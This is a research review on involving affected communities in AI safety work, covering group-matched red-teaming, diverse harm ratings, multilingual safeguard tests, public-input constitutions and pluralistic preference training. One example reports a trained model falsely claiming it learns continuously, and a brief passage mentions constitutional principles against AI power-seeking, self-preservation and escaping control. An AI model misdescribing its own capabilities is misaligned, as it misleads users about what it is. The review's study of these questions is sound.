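Five of the 20 participants had reactions such as a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that the future might not turn out well, which led the researchers to recommend further support. One participant felt that "the whole world is speaking to me", because a chatbot learns from what people in general have written. Nobody reported lasting distress, but the team did not follow participants over time. The study also had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the distress came from attacks on the participants'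 own group and how much from 45 minutes of unpleasant reading.

Most participants nevertheless valued the experience and wanted to do it again. Fourteen said that 45 minutes was too short. In interviews, participants described a sense of agency. They said they had stopped being passive users, had become good at exposing a machine's faults and were protecting others like them. These accounts deserve some weight, but they come from volunteers talking to the researchers who ran the session, and scores for positive feelings did not rise.

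The missing comparison between affected people and outsiders therefore matters ethically as well as scientifically. If outsiders could find the same failures, a developer would need a reason other than accuracy to ask the targets of a prejudice to provoke it in a model. A community might still want its own members to do the work because it doesn't trust anyone else to judge what is harmful.

Kim and colleagues suggest that counting good answers as findings too would be an easy way to reduce the strain. Participants had complained that the chatbots were prejudiced in many ways but kept repeating the same few safe replies. Collecting answers that participants found respectful would be less painful for them and useful to developers.

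### Insiders and outsiders in STAR

Weidinger and colleagues did include outsiders. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with the model. When the target was a group defined by race, gender or both, the researchers planned for members of that group to conduct half the attacks and outsiders the other half. They also varied the raters. Members of the targeted group alone rated 59 per cent of these conversations, outsiders alone rated 24 per cent, and both rated the rest.

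According to Kim and colleagues' summary, members of the targeted group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. The abstract of *STAR* likewise says that matching led to "more sensitive annotations", but does not claim that it led to more successful attacks.

More sensitive ratings are useful. If outsiders rate an insulting answer two out of four for harm and the people it insults rate it four, a developer who asks only outsiders may not fix it. But both groups are rating a conversation that somebody has already produced, so their ratings don't show who would find harms that others miss. Even a higher success rate among insiders wouldn't show this, since outsiders might have found all the same failures.

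### Ratings of generated images

The DIVE dataset gives the clearest figures on how far groups differ. For *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 people rated 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. The raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 groups, which combined two genders, three generations and five ethnic categories (Black, White, Latinx, South Asian and East Asian), with no Indigenous category.

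Raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table shows the probability that a rater from one group gave a higher score than a rater from another, where 0.50 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters above White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Women above men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Generation Z above Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

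All these differences are statistically significant but small. Someone who knew only that one rater was Black and the other White would guess the higher score correctly 57 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The gaps narrow when raters estimate harm to others, perhaps because White raters can partly predict what others will object to.

Averages can hide images that one group flags and everyone else passes, so Rastogi and colleagues also looked for those. For each image, they drew five ratings at random from one group and five from all the other raters, and counted the image as unsafe for each set if that set's average score exceeded a threshold. They repeated this 100 times and kept the images on which the two sets disagreed in the same direction at least half the time. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 images as biased that the other raters passed,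 about 6 per cent of the 450 images in the bias category. White raters passed 17 images that the others flagged.

This is evidence that some groups object to things that others accept, though it is probably weaker than the 100 repetitions make it seem. Each image had only about six ratings from each ethnic group, so repeatedly drawing five of them gives nearly the same panel every time. Some of the disagreements may depend on which six people saw the image. The researchers also favoured images that had divided earlier raters, so the 6 per cent doesn't apply to what an image generator normally produces.

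Every image the DIVE raters saw came from a public contest in which someone had already submitted it as unsafe. DIVE therefore measures who notices a harm when shown it, but not who would have thought to look for it.

It does suggest that existing checks are weak on bias. Rastogi and colleagues compared the diverse raters with people trained to apply a written safety policy and with two automated classifiers. The policy raters and both classifiers all passed 307 of the 450 bias images, and they missed many that the diverse raters considered harmful. They did better on sexually explicit images. Nobody recorded the policy raters' backgrounds, so they may have missed the bias because they hadn't experienced it or because the policy didn't forbid it. If the policy was the reason, a developer could rewrite it without changing who applies it.

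Broad categories are a poor guide to whom a developer should recruit. Young Black raters agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with other raters, while for Generation Z as a whole the ratio was only 1.04. A developer that recruited "young people" would get a mixture of views, and averaging them might hide the most distinctive ones.

### Who counts as a good rater

Developers often check raters against an answer key and drop those who do badly. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, show that the choice of key matters. They measured responsiveness to severity, which means how well a rater's scores follow the seriousness of a violation. A responsive rater's higher scores should go to worse cases, so that

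P(unsafe | score = s)

rises with s, where the key decides what is unsafe. Suppose a rater gives ten images a 3 and ten others a 4. If the key marks six of the first ten and nine of the second as unsafe, the higher score carries information. If it marks six in both, the rater's distinction between 3 and 4 means nothing according to that key. A second measure checks whether the rater can broadly separate safe images from unsafe ones.

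Mishra and colleagues applied both measures to DIVE. When they used the trained policy raters' answers as the standard, Latinx and East Asian groups scored lowest on the finer measure, though these groups separated safe from unsafe about as well as others did. When they used the answers of the rest of the crowd instead, Black groups scored lowest on both measures. These differences were significant at the 5 per cent level, but the paper shows their sizes only in charts.

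A company that trusted the crowd's key could therefore drop Black raters as unreliable because they saw something the crowd didn't. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups, and recommend picking the most responsive raters within each group. This helps, but it could still remove the group members who differ most from the key. Someone has to read the disputed cases to tell whether a rater is careless or perceptive.

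A separate dataset of 107,620 online comments offers some support for the idea that experience helps. Higher scores from raters aged 18 to 24 followed the crowd's judgement most closely, possibly because the comments came from websites that young people use most, so these raters knew the slang. Higher scores from LGBTQ+ raters and from raters to whom religion mattered followed it less closely.

### Safeguards in other languages

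Developers most obviously need help from outsiders with language. Safety research still focuses disproportionately on English, according to *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026).

Government bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested how much this matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the exercise to February 2025 and counts it among three published joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes. The full report is *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026).

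The institutes put about 700 prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. Fluent speakers judged whether each answer was acceptable, and their judgement overrode an automated judge's.

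Safeguards in the other languages were generally slightly weaker than in English, but every language was within about 10–15 per cent of the English result. Safeguards were also weaker in languages with plenty of training text, such as Mandarin and Japanese. In all languages, they were weakest against attempts to trick the model and strongest for intellectual property.

The speakers noticed problems that a single score would hide. In Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay, Mandarin and Cantonese, a model sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful help. Gibberish was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. In Korean, Japanese, French and Farsi, models avoided blunt refusals, which speakers would find impolite, so an outsider could mistake a refusal for an evasive yes. The automated judge was a useful start, but Vij and colleagues concluded that people are still needed to judge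 subtle cases.

These results are limited because the institutes used a single run for each language and had few people to judge the answers. Both models are also old, so the gap may be a different size in current ones.

The exercise supports including speakers of a language, which is not quite the same as including a marginalised community. Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages, while the others mostly translated prompts and judged answers. A developer could similarly hire a few Korean speakers without consulting any Korean organisation. All ten languages have millions of speakers, and none belongs to an Indigenous people such as the Māori or the Sámi. For a language with 2,000 speakers, nearly everyone who can judge the answers will belong to the people whose language it is, so the developer can't test its safeguards properly without them. Those speakers could refuse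 to help unless their people's institutions agreed.

Translation alone doesn't solve the problem either. Vij and colleagues found literal translations insufficient and recommend adapting prompts to each culture. But even a well-adapted prompt starts from a danger that someone thought of in English. A translated list would probably omit the mobile-money scams that worry researchers in Ghana, because its original writers had never encountered one.

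### Whether a model can stand in for absent people

Human raters are slow and expensive. Rating 1,000 images for DIVE took 637 people and cost about $14,300, at $22.50 per person. If a model could predict how each group would react, a developer could check millions of images and spare people the distress of viewing them.

Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small version of Google's Gemma model. They gave it the same instructions as the human raters and told it to answer as, for example, an Asian woman from Generation X. They then compared its scores with the real group's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

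Describing the group to the model raised the average tau from 0.024 to 0.23. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.23 means the model and the humans would agree on which of two images was worse about 61 times in 100. Giving the model examples of human ratings as well made almost no difference. Rastogi and colleagues call the improvement small and inconsistent, and say the model's ability to simulate people was low overall.

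The gains were also suspiciously similar, with the correlation rising from 0.009 to 0.217 for Black raters and from 0.029 to 0.235 for White raters. If the model had learned something specific about each group, the description might have helped more where the group's view was distinctive. The description may simply have made the model use the scale more like a person. A better test would check whether the simulated Black raters matched real Black raters more closely than the simulated White raters did. A larger, newer model might do better, though even the humans often disagreed with each other.

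Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, asked whom models resemble when nobody tells them whom to imitate. They had four open models, with between one and eight billion parameters, judge whether online messages were hateful, offensive, violent or unacceptable. They were most interested in "ghost predictions", labels that no human rater had given to the same message. The ghost prediction rate is

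GP = (number of messages with a label no human chose) / (number of messages).

Lai and colleagues built a profile of each model from how unusual these labels were, built similar profiles of human raters, and measured how close each rater's profile was to each model's. If a group resembled a model as much as everyone else did, about 25 per cent of its members would be among the quarter of raters closest to that model. The figure was about 22 per cent for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, the lowest of ten groups, and about 29 per cent for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, the highest. Lai and colleagues do not say whether any of the women from Oceania were Indigenous.

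The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the researchers suggest. They call it robust because it held for all four models on three datasets, and they suspect that the models' original training text is the cause. But the African group had 169 members, so 22 per cent is about 37 people and 25 per cent is about 42, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The same human raters also appear in every comparison, so the results do not independently confirm one another. When the researchers built the models' profiles from the dataset those raters had labelled, the African group's share ranged from 13 to 27 per cent across the models.

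Their finding about confidence matters more for anyone who hopes to replace human raters. All the models became less certain when humans disagreed, which is helpful. But on ghost predictions, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. A developer that asked people only about the cases where its model was unsure could therefore miss some cases where the model confidently disagreed with every human.

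A simulated rater is also trained mostly on what people have written. It may repeat common objections to a stereotype, but it is unlikely to produce one that nobody has published. Such unpublished objections are the main reason to ask affected people. The problem is worse for peoples who have little text online or whose rules keep some knowledge out of print.

Models may be more useful for deciding which people to ask. Lai and colleagues suggest sending uncertain or disputed messages to the human reviewers whose judgement a model is least likely to reproduce. This would make better use of reviewers' time and spare them from reading some of the routine abuse, but it works only if the developer has recruited those reviewers.

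## Whether public and group input changes the trained model

After a community reports a failure, the developer still has to change the model. Outsiders can influence that change by writing the principles in a constitution or by supplying ratings for preference training, and researchers have tried both. A team can test the effect of this input by comparing the behaviour of two models that differ only in whose judgements were used to train them. Most participants so far have been members of the general public, many of them in the United States.

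### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

The earliest experiment came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that seeks to give the public a say over AI. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model fine-tuned on principles gathered from the public. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* presents the experiment as a pilot.

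A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) calls the sample "roughly representative". The company's tools did not allow balancing by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot studies without this filter had attracted more spam. The filter probably improved the answers, but it would have excluded someone whose benefits an algorithm had stopped if she had never discussed generative AI.

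Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers gave them 21 statements to start, seven of them adapted from Anthropic's existing constitution. In pilots without such examples, participants were often confused and proposed things a constitution couldn't achieve. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

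The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and irrelevant proposals, which left 275 statements. They removed the demand that the AI report illegal activity because rewriting a constitution doesn't give a chatbot any means of contacting the police. They selected the statements with the widest support, merged those that overlapped, and turned each into an instruction. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting Public constitution has 75 principles.

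Finally, they trained two models by the constitutional method, in which a model compares answers using written principles. One used the Public constitution, and the other used the Standard constitution, 58 principles that Anthropic had written for Claude. Everything else was the same, including the original training text, the human ratings of helpfulness and the random seeds.

### Group-aware consensus

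To choose among the 275 statements, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus. The software first puts people who vote alike into the same opinion group. For each statement s, it then estimates the probability that a member of each group g agrees, and multiplies these probabilities together:

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s).

Suppose 95 per cent of a 700-member group and half of a 300-member group agree with a statement. An ordinary vote would give the statement 81.5 per cent support. Its group-aware score is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, so the smaller group's doubts count for much more than in the vote.

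In the experiment, scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70, and a statement needed at least 0.723 to be included. A statement with 85 per cent support in both groups would have scored 0.7225 and just missed. The threshold depended on the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, not on public opinion. The researchers counted 95 ideas in that document and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, to keep the documents comparable and the training stable. This also limited how much the public could add.

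The score protects only minorities that the software recognises as groups. It found two, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, which is more than the 1,002 participants, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Now imagine that a group of 700 includes fifteen members of one Indigenous people. All fifteen reject a statement about how freely a chatbot should retell traditional stories, and the other 685 accept it. In the second group, 95 per cent accept it. If the software takes each probability to be the share of members who agree, the score is

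(685 / 700) × 0.95 = 0.979 × 0.95 = 0.93,

and the statement passes easily. If the fifteen were a group of their own, their probability of agreeing would be 0 and so would the whole score. The outcome depends on whether fifteen people vote differently enough from everyone else, on enough subjects, for the software to separate them. On most statements about a chatbot they probably wouldn't.

Even a recognised minority can't add a principle that the larger group dislikes, though it can block one that it dislikes itself. A rule that rewards agreement also tends to favour statements nobody could object to. For example, the Public constitution includes instructions to choose the response with "the most good qualities", the one that is "most acceptable" and the one that is "most worthwhile". These leave the model to determine what counts as good.

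Huang and colleagues were encouraged by how little people disagreed. They measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median score was 0.25, which a statement would get if 80 per cent agreed, 5 per cent disagreed and the rest passed. They suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". That may be true of general principles but, as they point out, people who agree that a chatbot should be fair can still disagree about a particular answer.

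### How the two models differed

The models were about equally capable. MMLU tests general knowledge and reasoning, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. For the last two rows, paid American raters chatted with two models at once and picked the response they preferred. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
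|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

It is unclear which model did better on harm. Huang and colleagues label the score "Harmfulness" in their table, which would make the Standard model more harmful. In the text they call it harmlessness, which reverses the result, but they then say that people found the Standard model slightly more "helpful", which seems to be a slip. Harmlessness is probably the right label, because raters picked the responses they preferred, so a higher score should be better. If so, the public's principles made the model slightly worse on harm. The difference is small either way. A gap of 22 Elo points means that one model would win about 53 in 100 comparisons, and the researchers describe the difference as only just statistically significant.

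The clearest difference was on social bias, measured with BBQ, a test that includes questions nobody can answer from the information given. A question might describe two job applicants, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and ask which was bad at the job. A biased model picks the wheelchair user instead of replying that it can't tell. The Public model had a lower bias score on all nine social dimensions tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Nine independent results would all favour the Public model only 1 time in 512 if the two models were equally biased, but these results are weaker evidence because the same two models produced all of them, so they aren't independent.

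Training on the public's principles made the model's political opinions less like the public's. Huang and colleagues compared the models' answers to survey questions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. The Public model resembled every group less than the Standard model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers think this is because the public's principles favoured impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion.

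The same caution might explain part of the improvement on bias, since "I can't tell" is the right answer to BBQ's unanswerable questions. But the Public model was sometimes more willing to take a position than the Standard model. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why it wasn't, while the Standard model answered that it had no view. The Public model also argued against dogfighting, while the Standard model changed the subject.

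In one example, when asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model incorrectly answered that it was learning continuously and getting smarter with more data, while the Standard model correctly answered that its knowledge was fixed by its training. Huang and colleagues connect the Public model's answer to a principle that favours responses showing "learning from mistakes and improvement". The Public constitution also has several principles about honesty, but the model had no instructions for handling conflicts between principles. Two of the researchers wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models, so these examples show that such differences can occur but not how often.

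The experiment therefore shows fairly well that a different constitution can produce a different model, but not that public authorship caused the improvement. The Public constitution was longer, mostly described behaviour to adopt instead of behaviour to avoid, and left out duplicates, any of which might have affected training. An employee who added a disability principle to Anthropic's own list might have got a similar result. The team also trained only one model on each constitution and had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its principles.

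### What became of marginalised communities

One of the 21 starting statements was that the AI should "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". The researchers had tagged it as potentially controversial. It does not appear among the 75 principles or the statements they merged, so it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Huang and colleagues don't include it in their examples of rejected statements, and the paper's text gives no score for it. A starting statement about correcting historical injustices is also missing from the principles.

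Participants agreed that the AI should treat everyone equally, avoid racism and sexism, and accept people of different races, religions and economic backgrounds. They seem to have supported equal treatment but not priority for people who are worse off. Readers who think fairness requires such priority will see this as the majority protecting its position, while others will see a reasonable public rejecting a contested political view.

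The American public's constitution also lacks a protection that matters more for peoples outside the United States. Anthropic's constitution has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The researchers offered participants a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives, but no similar principle made it into the public's document. An Indigenous people in the Amazon might well prefer the company's document on this point. Asking a national public for rules can weaken protections for people outside that public, even when the process is fair to everyone who takes part.

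By contrast, participants proposed three statements about disability, which none of the starting statements mentioned and no specific principle in Anthropic's constitution covered. The researchers combined them into a principle favouring responses that are understanding of disabled people and accessible to them. This is the best evidence in the experiment for the argument from knowledge, because outsiders supplied something the developer had left out. The evidence would be stronger if anyone knew whether disabled people had proposed the statements. The researchers did not break down the votes by demographic group, to protect privacy.

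None of this evidence is about safety in the narrow sense. The last 15 principles in Anthropic's constitution mostly concern threats to humanity and an AI's desire for power, self-preservation or an identity of its own. The public constitution has only a handful of comparable principles, including one against responses that might "control, rule, or lead humans". Nobody tested whether this difference affected how the models would behave if they had a chance to escape human control.

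### Training on one group's judgements

People can also contribute to training by rating particular answers, which doesn't require them to state a principle. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany scored a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity (rude, disrespectful or threatening language) and emotional awareness. The researchers used a model without safety training and sometimes told it to reply as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. Each person scored five answers on all five qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings.

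The researchers trained seven small open models, with between one and fourteen billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. They mostly used direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model. In the formula for preference training, it replaces the reward for an answer y with

s(y) = log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where π(y) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer and π₀(y) is the probability it gave before this training. At the start, s is 0 for every answer, so the formula gives the preferred answer a 50 per cent chance of winning. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the figure rises to 80 per cent. The method therefore pushes the model directly towards answers that its raters liked.

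The models behaved differently depending on whose ratings they were trained on. The table shows each measure averaged across the seven models. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 1, and emotional awareness is the share of answers that show it.

| Comparison | Quality | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
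| White raters' instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |

These effects were between 3.5 and 5 points on a 100-point scale. Users might not notice a change that small in a single conversation, but it could matter over millions of conversations. The effects were also specific. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change the model's emotional awareness.

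When Ali and colleagues trained models on both qualities at once, direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 0.159, while another algorithm using the same ratings reduced it by only 0.020. That gap is about four times as large as the one between women's and men's ratings. The choice of algorithm could therefore matter more than the choice of raters, which gives some support to sceptics who regard safety as mostly technical.

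### Majority vote or every rating

On average, about three people judged each answer, and their scores differed about 85 per cent of the time. Developers have to decide how to handle such disagreements before training a model. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of doing this, all with toxicity ratings on a five-point scale.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
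| Average the ratings and round | 0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 0.158 |
| Take one rater at random | 0.146 |
| Use only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53 per cent better than taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety and that "inclusive approaches enhance safety outcomes". If they are right, developers who listen to minorities get safer models, and the arguments from knowledge and fairness both support listening to them.

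However, averaging did almost as well, even though it doesn't preserve disagreement. Suppose three people rate one answer 1, 3 and 5, and three others all rate another answer 3. Both answers average 3, so the developer can no longer tell that somebody found the first one extremely toxic. If preserving the minority's objection explained the safety gain, averaging should have lost much of it.

Majority vote may have done badly simply because about three raters choosing among five possible scores will often produce no majority. The researchers broke ties at random, so for ratings of 1, 3 and 5, majority vote meant picking one of the three at random. That would explain why it barely beat choosing a rater at random. If 30 people had judged each answer, majority vote might have done much better, but it would also have more reliably discarded the views of a minority of two or three.

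The methods probably also differed in how much training data they had. Ali and colleagues collected 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers. Keeping every rating uses all 5,475, while averaging and majority vote leave one score for each answer. If people disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of answers, only around 260 remained for the full-consensus method. Ali and colleagues don't report how many training examples each method had, and consensus may have done poorly only because it had so few. The amount of data can't explain all the differences, because averaging and majority vote both start with one score per answer and still gave quite different results.

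The safest reading is that developers shouldn't discard ratings. That advice is useful and also helps minorities, but a developer could follow it with a thousand very similar raters. A test of inclusion would need to compare a mixed group of raters with a uniform group of the same size, which Ali and colleagues did not do.

### Who decides what counts as better

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity and emotional awareness of all the trained models. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores 85 per cent of the time on average. That is decent agreement, but it shows only that its scores mostly match the standards of two experts.

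Black participants had been more inclined than White participants to see emotional awareness in the chatbot's answers, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. The Black raters may have valued something that GPT-4o-mini, which judged the models, didn't count as emotional awareness. A model trained to match one group's idea of that quality will score lower if the judge uses a different one. So the scores don't necessarily show that using Black people's feedback made the models worse, which would contradict the claim that inclusion improves them.

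On toxicity, where Ali and colleagues report how consistent each group was, Black raters agreed with one another somewhat more than White raters did, which suggests they weren't careless. But the study had only 138 Black participants, who could have supplied at most 690 ratings of each quality.

A fairer test would have Black and White raters each judge both sets of models without knowing which was which. If Black raters preferred the models trained on Black people's feedback, the training would have worked for them, regardless of the automated judge's scores. Those scores would be more convincing if both groups preferred the same models. The same problem affects the women's ratings, which look better for safety only because training on them produced responses that GPT-4o-mini scored as less toxic.

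Raters can only express preferences among the answers they are shown. Ali and colleagues summarise research behind the Community Alignment dataset, which Lily Zhang and others published in 2025. Zhang and her colleagues compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied much less than the people's. Suppose a user asks how to look after her ageing father, and all four answers recommend a care home in slightly different words. A rater who thinks the family should look after him cannot express that preference by choosing among them, so the developer will not learn of it. Zhang and her colleagues therefore propose ways of sampling more varied answers before asking people to compare them.

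### OpenAI's Model Spec

In August 2025 OpenAI reported its own attempt to collect public input. The company's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance inside OpenAI, so a change to the Spec could eventually affect a great many users. OpenAI had announced a major update to the Spec that February, when it was already running pilot studies with around 1,000 people (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025).

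For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to twenty prompts. About a third lived in the United States, and others in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, three of which OpenAI had generated to cover different realistic opinions. This partly deals with the problem of overly similar answers, but OpenAI still chose the prompts and the opinions.

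OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI concluded that the public largely agrees with its principles. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec.

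An average of 80 per cent could also include a group that agrees much less often. If 950 people agreed with the rankings 82 per cent of the time and 50 people agreed only 42 per cent of the time, the average would still be 80 per cent. OpenAI looked mainly for preferences shared across the crowd. It acknowledges that disagreements reveal cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone, and leaves these disagreements for later research.

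OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording for the Spec, and checked whether the wording brought the rankings closer to people's choices. In the other, a researcher read people's reasons and proposed changes. The researcher was slower but noticed subtler points, such as that people wanted a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

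Company reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or as infeasible. Proposals were less likely to be adopted the higher they sat in the hierarchy of rules that decides which instructions take precedence. The participants did not see the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised them as their own. This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder. There was still a case for some of the company's caution, because participants judged each answer in isolation, and a rule that seems harmless in one conversation could allow political manipulation on a large scale.

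OpenAI said that the changes it had adopted would appear in the next version of the Spec. In its post, it did not report retraining a model on the new wording or comparing a model's behaviour before and after. Huang and colleagues made that kind of comparison with models they had trained for research, but they do not report that Anthropic deployed the Public model. Public input could also change a commercial model if a company added a single idea from such an experiment, such as the disability principle, without replacing its own constitution with the public's.

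The published evidence is much stronger for research models than for the models people use every day. Companies could improve this evidence fairly easily by publishing which principles came from outside the company and running the same tests on models trained with and without them.

### Asking a people instead of a public

Some researchers have started with marginalised groups instead of a national sample. In 2024 Stevie Bergman and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published STELA, a method for finding out which norms a community wants a chatbot to follow. They discussed a language model's outputs with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. Discussion lets people explain themselves and change their minds, which voting on Polis does not. Meeting separately also keeps a group's view from being lost in a national average. STELA was designed to find out what communities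 want, which comes before training a model and testing the result.

In their experiments, neither Huang and colleagues, Ali and colleagues nor OpenAI asked an Indigenous people, through its own institutions, what a model should do. Huang and colleagues could not balance their sample by race, so they can't say how many Native Americans took part. Ali and colleagues had six participants who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, far too few to train a separate model on. OpenAI recruited individuals, some of whom may have been Indigenous. The effects these teams measured may not hold for Māori, Sámi or Navajo participants.

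A larger sample wouldn't solve this by itself. If Ali and colleagues had recruited 600 Native Americans instead of six, they could have trained a model on "Native American" ratings, but those ratings would have blended the views of hundreds of nations. The 600 individuals also couldn't have consented on behalf of any of those nations.

An experiment that avoided both problems might start with one people's language institution. The institution could write a constitution or choose the raters, train an open model on its own computers, and compare it with the same model trained on the developer's principles. It would also need to choose the judges. Otherwise its input could be counted as worse because an outside model scored it, as happened to the Black raters' feedback in Ali and colleagues' study. The institution might prefer to keep the test questions private, as Te Hiku Media does.

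Te Hiku has already done something close to this with speech recognition. Its language experts held back a flawed version of the model, and its engineers retrained it. Indigenous people's judgement clearly changed the trained model, and they decided what counted as an improvement. They could do so because Te Hiku owned the model, whereas a people that advises OpenAI or Anthropic depends on the company to act on their advice.

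## Whether inclusion changes decisions about deployment

A company that has listened to a community still decides for itself whether to release its model. Building a data centre to run the model usually requires a government permit, which a court can cancel, so communities have more legal means of challenging a data centre than a model release.

### Consultation, consent and enforceable participation

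Consultation requires a developer or government to ask people what they think and consider the answer. A consent requirement means it must stop if they refuse. Enforceable participation gives people a defined role in the decision and a remedy if the decision-maker ignores them.

| Arrangement | What the decision-maker must do | If the community objects |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary consultation | Whatever it has promised | It may go ahead |
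| Legal duty to consult | Give notice and information, listen, and respond to serious concerns | It may go ahead, but a court can cancel a decision made without proper consultation |
| Consent | Get the community's agreement before starting | It must stop or change the plan |
| Enforceable participation | Respect the powers that a contract, purchasing rule or law gives the community | The result depends on those powers, which the community can enforce |

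*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI governance to move "from consultation to enforceable participation". For high-risk systems, it proposes paid community steering bodies and independent audits with community representatives. Affected groups would have authority over what developers test first and over the thresholds for deployment. People harmed by a system would get redress, including public incident reports and prompt repairs. The paper proposes writing these rights into contracts, procurement requirements or regulation.

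Communities could gain a say over deployment through contracts, purchasing rules or laws. A Māori language institution could license its recordings on condition that its own experts approve any model trained on them before it goes on sale, but such a contract works only if the community has something the developer wants. A health department could buy transcription software only from firms that let patient organisations suspend its use, though this rule would cover only what the government buys. A legislature could require community approval for certain systems, whoever builds or buys them. A law reaches furthest, but it needs a government willing to pass and enforce it.

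The proposal takes up one paragraph of an appendix, and nobody has tested it. The paper's experiment instead tested whether four models noticed conflicts and ambiguities in 91 invented requests. Bao and colleagues define legitimate stakeholders broadly, as groups whose welfare, rights, role, expertise or accountability a system's decision materially affects. For a hospital chatbot, that could include patients, doctors, managers and insurers. A First Nation with a seat on such a steering body would have more power than a survey respondent, but it could still be outvoted.

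### Inside AI companies in 2022 and 2023

In *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London studied which forms of participation AI companies used. They interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023, nine from AI companies and three outside experts.

The interviewees most often mentioned consulting people outside the company about a product's design or usability. These people were generally specialists, not members of the public. Many interviewees could name methods such as citizens' juries, but few described using them. Groves and colleagues concluded that the companies' piecemeal efforts gave participants no power to decide anything and had little lasting effect.

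Interviewees described several obstacles:

- **Cost and skills.** Participation took time and money, and few staff had experience of working with communities. One interviewee thought that making language models truthful was a higher priority.
- **Scattered responsibility.** Nobody clearly had the job of organising participation, and companies didn't reward the staff who took it on.
- **Fear of exploitation.** Some staff worried about using marginalised people for publicity, and felt unable to do the deeper work that would avoid it.
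- **Secrecy.** Publishing their methods might give something away to competitors or damage the company's reputation.
- **Lack of context.** Members of the public found it hard to discuss a general model without a particular use in mind.

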